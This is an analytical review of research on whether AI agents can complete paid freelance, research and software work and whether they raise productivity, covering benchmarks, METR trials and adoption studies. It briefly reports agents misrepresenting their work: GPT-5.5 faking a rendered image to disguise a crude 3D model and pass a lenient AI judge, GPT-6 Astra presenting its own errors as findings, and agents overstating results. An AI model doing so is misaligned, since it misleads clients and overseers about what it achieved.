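In about half of SWE-Lancer's tasks, the model has to write the code. Professional engineers wrote end-to-end tests for the benchmark, whereas SWE-bench reuses a project's own tests. In an end-to-end test, a program operates the app as a user would, for example by logging in and submitting an expense, and checks what appears on the screen. The test works regardless of what the model names its functions, and it can catch a change that looks right in the code but leaves the feature broken.

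In the other tasks, the model takes the place of a manager and chooses among several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem. The correct choice is the proposal that the real manager picked.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800 on the public part of the benchmark, or about two fifths. That share overstates how much of the work it could do, because about $150,000 was credit for choosing between other people's proposals, and a model will get some of those choices right by luck. It solved 26.2% of the coding jobs, worth about $58,000. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which describes a cheaper benchmark modelled on SWE-Lancer, summarises the result as leading models failing most tasks.

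A job's price was a poor measure of its difficulty. METR noted that price did not predict whether models succeeded at a job, perhaps because clients also pay for urgency or raise the price when nobody takes the job. The share of dollars an agent earns therefore doesn't indicate the share of hours it could save.

### The Remote Labor Index

Agents do best at programming, so it is a favourable test of their ability to do paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected a much wider range of jobs, including architecture, video, product design, music and data analysis. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, who had done an average of 89 jobs each, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. After adding a few projects from other sources and discarding many unsuitable ones, they had 240.

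Each project includes the brief, any files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise (a pointed oval), and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold. In another, the freelancer gets a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and must produce a clean plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours.

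The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, which probably made the test easier for agents. They also left out software that an evaluator couldn't open in a browser, which excludes much of the programming that agents are good at. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. The index therefore doesn't estimate the share of all freelance work that agents can do, which could be higher or lower.

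### How evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. If the professional's version has small flaws, evaluators overlook similar flaws in the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

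The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that they were right, because two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The audits are more informative. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that had passed, and they re-examined deliverables from 50 random projects without finding any that evaluators had wrongly failed. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful failure rate of up to 5.8%, so an agent that scored 2.5% might have deserved as much as 8%.

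Manus, a general-purpose agent, achieved that 2.5%, the best score at launch in October 2025. Its six successful projects were cheaper than average, together costing $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total for all projects. GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

Most of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, damaged or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and some deliverables had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking closely at a building design or playing a game. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive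 charts.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores rose slowly at first, then very quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026, and Anthropic reported the November results when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
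| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% even if the model had failed the remaining 22.

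Better models explain only part of the rise. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and the agents that operated a desktop had an hour by default. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents had more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing. A second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would, and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This addressed the weakness that Mazeika and colleagues had identified, that agents didn't notice their own mistakes. The center found that the second agent improved results, but it did not test the 2025 agents in the new setup, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the models alone.

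The setup can't explain the whole difference in scores, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same help as Fable 5, apart from the smaller budget, and did about half as well or worse. The gap between 15.8% and 41.3% is also far larger than chance would produce. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%.

A more lenient grader could also raise scores, so it matters that people still judge the July deliverables. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models, but it was far too lenient on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to fake the realistic picture that was supposed to show it. Evaluators notice this as soon as they open the 3D file, but a judge that can't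 operate the software properly has only the attractive picture to assess.

### What the rise does to the conclusions of 2025

Mazeika and colleagues concluded in 2025 that "most economically valuable remote work currently remains far beyond" the capabilities of AI agents. This was a reasonable description of the agents they tested and a useful corrective to the benchmark scores of the time. Manus was failing 97.5% of these projects in the same summer that Altman wrote that agents could do real cognitive work.

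The low score was much weaker evidence about how long this would last. An automation rate near zero doesn't distinguish a hopeless agent from one that makes a single disqualifying mistake per project. The paper's second measure did, by having evaluators judge which of two agents' deliverables was closer to acceptable. On that measure, newer models were already doing steadily better. The best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which disproved arguments based on the 2.5% that progress on benchmarks had little to do with paid work, or that agents would need many years to do any of it.

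Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate also doesn't mean that 41.3% of freelancers' work has disappeared. It still fails nearly three in five projects, and a client doesn't know beforehand which ones. But a failed attempt may waste little of the client's time. If an agent has a 41.3% chance of completing a project that would take a professional 11.5 hours, it saves an expected 4.7 hours of work. The evaluators in 2025 needed 11 minutes on average to reach a verdict. A client who has no professional version for comparison would need longer, and better work takes longer to check, but checking could take much longer than 11 minutes and still save time overall. When the success rate was 2.5%, the expected saving was only 17 minutes, so trying the agent was barely worthwhile.

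The calculation assumes that longer projects are no harder for agents, which seems to be true on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased, so it chose not to calculate a time horizon of the kind that Kwa and colleagues introduced for software. The agents could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they took a few minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. These results make the lack of a relationship between price and success on SWE-Lancer less surprising, although SWE-Lancer covers only programming, where length usually matters.

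### Epoch AI's own work

Unlike a freelancer's client, who has to put everything in the brief, an employer can expect staff to know how things are done or to look it up. Epoch AI tried to test agents on this kind of in-house work in February 2026. Its researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people there had done, favouring tasks from his own job and ones he expected to be hard. The agents failed all three, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

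In October, Epoch extended the idea into its Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marks the results against a rubric based on what it expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

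A score of 65% can leave a person with more than a third of the work, because the models tended to meet the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, the agent had to run a small pilot experiment for a study of AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

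In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It put too much information on its chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A colleague would spot this fault at a glance. The mistake in the pilot experiment is more dangerous, because a report with a confident but false conclusion looks like a good one until somebody asks why so many answers are missing.

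Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and research and graphic design are not typical office work. The choice of tasks also makes progress harder to see. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, the average can stay below 100% even as staff hand more of their work to agents. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing, which has a similar effect.

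None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the standard for an employee. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index that month. The two results are easier to reconcile given that a freelancer's client wants a particular file and can say what should be in it, while Epoch wanted, among other things, sound judgement about which experiment to run and what its result meant.

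### Research results that the original researchers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split between execution and judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published, so a model couldn't have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions reviewed the results and rejected both.

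This test of acceptance is unusually demanding because the judges knew the problem from their own work, but it is also very small. Agents that satisfy such researchers fairly often could still be rejected twice, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please when somebody else answers it differently. The finding about the engineering is better supported because it agrees with the results on programming benchmarks.

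A different test at Epoch, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), does not rely on anyone's opinion. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the original method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, and Epoch measured how much their methods improved a model. The best one achieved 15% of the gain from the human method. The agents' write-ups also overstated their findings, much as GPT-6 Astra did with its pilot experiment. A single human method is a narrow target, and most human researchers would also fail to match a published advance on request. But the result makes it less likely that the rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were only a matter of taste.

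### Tasks that OpenAI's and Google's staff assign

AI companies have many more real tasks to draw on, because their own employees give work to agents all day. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

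The figures are more modest than that definition suggests. OpenAI published new data in November in a second *Research acceleration* report. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is consistent with the definition, since a system that "can" do a three-day task may do so only occasionally. But an employer who read the September announcement might have expected an intern that finishes more than half of such tasks.

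Success rates at different task lengths give a time horizon, much as in METR's method, but the inputs are less controlled. Employees who delegate a task don't normally do it by hand as well, so the human time has to be estimated. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate. Google published comparable data in Gemini 4 Argon's model card, the technical document that accompanies the model.

Naam compared the two companies' horizons with the METR-style horizons that benchmarks would predict, which he calculated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also compared them with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. All the comparisons use an 80% success rate.

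| Prediction | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the same models' index scores | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Converted from the best index score on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam says OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast suggests. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, and that real work is messier, even in computer science. He therefore thinks forecasters should rely on the companies' data now that it exists.

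The direction of the gap is believable, since agents also did worse on METR's messier tasks and on Epoch's open-ended ones. Its size depends heavily on the comparison. Naam's 26.7 hours is a prediction for the best model available, and it looks too high. If the working week in METR's later tests is a 50% horizon and the success curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours, roughly a quarter of Naam's figure. The ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the same models, are therefore a better measure of the gap.

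Naam lists three objections himself. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, because a model's horizon doesn't follow exactly from its scores on other tests. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Such a lead can't account for much of the gap, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent rate, and the comparison is between predictions and results for the same models.

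The third objection, that some of the tasks may be impossible, is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a researcher may well ask an agent to pursue an idea that can't work. If one delegated task in ten were impossible, the agent would have to complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a success curve like GPT-5's, this alone would shorten the apparent horizon by a factor of about 2.4. If more than one task in five were impossible, the agent couldn't reach 80% at any task length.

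The human times are also hard to compare, because OpenAI's researchers know their own code and METR's participants were newcomers. On METR's software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If that ratio holds at OpenAI, and its estimates refer to its own researchers, a task that OpenAI puts at 12 minutes might take METR's participants 1 to 3.6 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between twofold and sevenfold, and a modest share of impossible tasks could explain much of the rest. But METR's comparison was small, and the ratio could be quite different for AI research.

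Other differences support Naam's view. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to manage, so agents would succeed less often on a random sample of their work. People also help these agents, whereas METR's agents get no human help. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

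The slow growth from June to October is harder to interpret. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If staff handed over the easy tasks first, a task that takes a person an hour may have been harder in October than in June, and the success rate at that length could have stayed flat while the agents improved. Giving every new model the same tasks would settle this, but models might become familiar with those tasks, which is also a risk with benchmarks.

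An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still be useful to the researcher who delegates to it. On a three-hour task, it saves an expected 83 minutes of work. Delegating takes the researcher less time than that, about 55 minutes on average, assuming five minutes on instructions, 45 on review and, when the agent gets the task wrong, ten on a failed repair.

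## Whether agents raise the output of people and firms

Success rates and review times are only indirect evidence of whether agents raise output. Several studies have measured the effect more directly by comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR ran the best-known comparison of this kind between February and June 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

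Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on, splitting up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. If AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. If it wasn't, they had to avoid generative AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, submitted each change for the project's normal review, and reported their total working time, including revisions after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

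The coin flip applied to tasks rather than people, so the trial compared each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. The developers also defined the tasks before the flip, which helped avoid a problem in some earlier studies. Those studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code or by making it easy to split one change into several.

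The measure of AI's effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a positive number means that AI made the work slower. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw averages put S at 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would take an hour by hand took about 71 minutes.

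The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning researchers a saving of 38%. The developers' predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI. This is a good reason to discount reports like the one in Altman's June post that scientists were two or three times as productive.

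### Why AI slowed them down

Earlier experiments had found large speed-ups. In one cited by Becker and colleagues, Peng and colleagues found a 56% speed-up, but the participants were writing a basic web server from scratch, and a model will have been trained on many of those. The developers in METR's study were changing large, old programs that they knew extremely well.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the difference, using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other ten. They warn that 246 tasks are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups, so these findings are suggestive at best.

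One of the five is over-optimism. The developers thought AI was helping, so they didn't switch it off when it slowed them down, though they were free to. In principle, that freedom should have kept any slowdown small.

Another factor is how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had done before than on unfamiliar ones. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a codebase, said an agent had no chance of doing better there. This fits METR's finding, from its work on time horizons, that contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers to change METR's own software, so an agent has to work much faster to save a maintainer time than to save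 a contractor time.

The other three explanations concern the AI. The projects were large and complicated, and developers said the tools sometimes made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code. The tools also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which strange-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it. Finally, the tools were unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to the code they did accept. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts. Because of this extra work, delegating to an agent can take more time than it saves, even when the agent often succeeds.

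Evidence from the trial weakens some of the obvious objections to it. The developers mostly used leading models, and they broke the ban on AI in only three of the 54 recordings checked. Those who used a similar editor with and without AI still slowed down by 24% when using AI, so having to learn a new editor doesn't explain the result.

Other objections remain open. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so they may have been doing more than the issue required. However, those who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed down less than the others, when the extra work should have slowed them down more. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, so they may have accepted a slower pace because it was easier. More practice might also have helped. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is not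 long for a tool that changes how somebody works.

### What 16 developers can't show

Becker and colleagues say their trial does not show that AI slows down most programmers, people in other occupations, or even these developers on every task. They regard their results as consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. They also expected that better models could speed up the same developers in the same projects.

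The confidence interval accounts for chance in how tasks were assigned to the two groups, but results could vary much more between trials with different people, projects or tools. The blog post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates this variation by assuming that AI's effect differs between settings about as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% cut in working time to a 193% increase, even without further progress in AI, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The assumption may not suit programming, but the range is a reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a general property of AI tools in 2025.

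### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The design was much the same, but METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

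| Group | Change in working time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers. The minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI, so an hour's work took them about 49 minutes. The phrase is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for these developers as "essentially unchanged", apparently a misreading of the 18% as another slowdown.

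Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The change among the original developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is more informative, because a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests it is larger than chance would usually produce. But only ten of the 16 came back, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks than before.

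METR considers the new data unreliable for a similar reason. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they left some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

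Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 4.5 of the 20 hours, or 22.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of a trial of the AI, the trial will show no saving.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. METR therefore thinks the follow-up probably underestimates how much time AI saved.

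Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. Others had started choosing tasks that agents were good at, so the time saved might be worth less than it seemed.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the follow-up's data to look for a larger effect among some of the tasks. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. For the developer who gained most, it was 25%. If the missing tasks were like those expected to shorten substantially, the true average would still be modest. But a task that falls from 20 hours to two is a much more extreme case, and the data don't show how many of those the developers held back. Based largely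 on talking to participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but it doesn't say by how much.

### Speed, value and newer models

METR has since tried several methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that seven of its technical staff finished the tasks in those sessions 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much their productivity rose.

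One reason for the caution is that people take on different work when AI makes some tasks much faster. METR distinguishes between AI's effects on the tasks people would have done anyway, on the tasks they now do, and on the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend four hours of an eight-hour day on her usual work, at her usual speed, and the other four using an agent to build charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The same day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI, so she is 5.5 times as fast at the tasks she now does. But she would never have spent a week on those charts. If they are worth as much to her project as six hours of her usual work, her day produces the value of ten usual hours instead of eight, a 25% increase.

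In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, who reported larger gains in speed than in value (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

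The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), again uses random assignment but compares two models. In this pilot from November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a language model (trains it further for a particular purpose). Some worked with Claude Fable 5 and the others with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

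Everybody had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to work without AI. But the result measures only the difference between two models. Compared with working by hand, the total effect of Fable 5 is much larger than 1.8 if Opus 4.6 already saved a lot of time, and smaller if Opus 4.6 slowed people down. Making a program faster also suits agents well, because they can measure every attempt.

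### Projects and companies that adopted agents

Public records of software projects cover many thousands of people over months or years, compared with a few dozen people in trials like METR's. But the people in those records chose whether and when to start using AI. Researchers usually deal with this through difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a project that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in a similar project that didn't. If the adopter's monthly commits (recorded sets of changes) rise by 50% and the other project's by 20%, they attribute the 30-point difference to the tool. This works only if the two projects would have changed in the same way without the tool.

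He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied it to 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but had similar activity and numbers of contributors over the previous six months.

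In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by 41%, and both stayed high. A further analysis suggested that these increases slowed later work.

The main threat to this reading is that a team may well install a new tool when it is about to start on a large feature. Its code would then have grown quickly and become more complicated even without Cursor. Matching projects on their past activity can't remove differences in their plans. Some of the comparison projects probably also used AI without leaving a settings file, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so they were very different from the ones in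 METR's trial.

A study of companies came to a more favourable result. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a page by Schulz on Cursor's own site, summarises research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Sarkar looked at organisations that were already using Cursor when its agent became the default mode. Compared with organisations that didn't use Cursor, they merged 39% more pull requests after the change. The share of changes they later had to undo did not rise significantly, and the share of bug fixes fell slightly.

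Splitting up work can easily inflate the number of merged pull requests, but the average one didn't get significantly smaller in lines or files. The choice of comparison group is a more serious problem. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that Sarkar compared 24 organisations with only eight, so one or two unusual companies in the smaller group could noticeably shift the result. Companies that had chosen Cursor early may also have been growing faster or hiring more programmers than companies that hadn't.

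Sarkar's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from METR's first trial. The trial timed tasks that developers had defined beforehand, while Sarkar measured how much got merged. A developer who takes 19% longer over each task but has an agent working on something else in the meantime could merge more in a week. The agents may also have helped ordinary company programmers more than they helped people with five years' experience of one codebase.

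Other evidence concerns how often projects accept agents' work. Watanabe and colleagues, whom He and colleagues cite, found that projects had merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Cursor reports that users merged between 59% and 67% of the pull requests that its cloud agents opened in June 2026. Merging shows that somebody accepted the change, which passing hidden tests does not. But these figures have no comparison group, and they leave out attempts that developers discarded before opening a pull request. They also exclude the time spent on instructions and review, so a high merge rate could accompany a gain, a loss or no change in developers' output.

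### From lines of code to finished software

The largest study follows the work further, from writing code to publishing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used GitHub records and Microsoft's internal data on more than 100,000 developers to compare three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work under a developer's supervision; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

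They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable, because many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. The table shows the increase after developers adopted all three generations.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
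| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase in commits does not carry through to releases. The figure for releases may exclude autonomous agents, since an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management notes that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases. The numbers fit this, as autocomplete raised releases by 10% and supervised agents by 20%, which compound to about 32%. If so, the fair comparison is with the 2.4-fold increase in commits from autocomplete and supervised agents, and the drop is still steep.

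As with Cursor, developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues did more than most to address this. They required each comparison developer to have opened a pull request on the matching date, and they ran the same analysis on two non-AI coding tools. The effects of those tools were very small, which suggests that a burst of activity around adoption explains little of the result.

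Total output will have risen by less than the table suggests, because each developer's percentage change counts equally, however little that person produced. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The typical developer who adopted an agent had been making two or three commits a week, and the effects were larger among less active developers.

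The commit and release figures also cover different people. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had already published some. That was 7,335 of the 57,377 people in the commit figures for GitHub's autonomous agent. If those were the more active developers, on whom AI had less effect, the change of sample explains part of the drop in AI's measured effect between commits and releases.

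Demirer and colleagues found similar evidence outside GitHub when they counted new programs in four online stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge. In all four stores, total use of the new apps in the first three months after launch was no higher than it had been for earlier apps. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

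### How a gain gets lost on the way

The simplest reason for the drop is that writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes 40% of the time to get a new feature to users, and an agent does it instantly, the same team can deliver at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many features. The team reaches that figure only if everyone who used to write code moves to design, review and release, and is equally good at them.

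Demirer and colleagues describe what happens when people don't move. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the important quantity is how easily one can replace the other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe. At one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of reviewers. The researchers' estimate is 0.25, which is close to the recipe. If human effort stays the same, output at the next stage then rises by a factor of

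[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where A is the factor by which the earlier stage grew, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage would grow if the earlier one grew by 1%. Suppose θ is 0.5. Three times as much code then raises the output of the next stage by 24%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. Once reviewers have more code than they can handle, giving them still more achieves almost nothing, and the same thing happens again at every later stage.

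This suggests an agent that saves reviewers a little time could be worth more than one that writes code much faster. The limit would rise if agents wrote code that needed less review or took over some of the reviewing.

The review *Vibe Coding* cites figures on 22,000 developers, published by the analytics company Faros AI in May 2026. They showed lasting gains for individuals, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. The review doesn't mention a comparison group, and teams that took on more ambitious work would also have seen more bugs. Still, one would expect this pattern if code was arriving faster than people could check it.

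### Evidence from one AI company

Altman forecast in January 2025 that agents would change the output of companies. If that is happening anywhere, it is most likely at a company that builds them. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data on the company's models, computing power and staff, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

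If that is right, AI was raising the company's pace of progress by roughly three quarters, a far larger effect than the 30% increase in releases on GitHub. But METR could only compare Anthropic with its own past, not with a version of the company that didn't use AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but better ideas or better staff could also have caused it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

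Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic is about as favourable a setting as one could find, because it is full of people who build agents for a living and work on problems that a computer can score.

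### The missing white-collar jobs

If agents were replacing office workers on a large scale, employment figures might show it. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios's article on the report, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and the report named AI as a possible cause.

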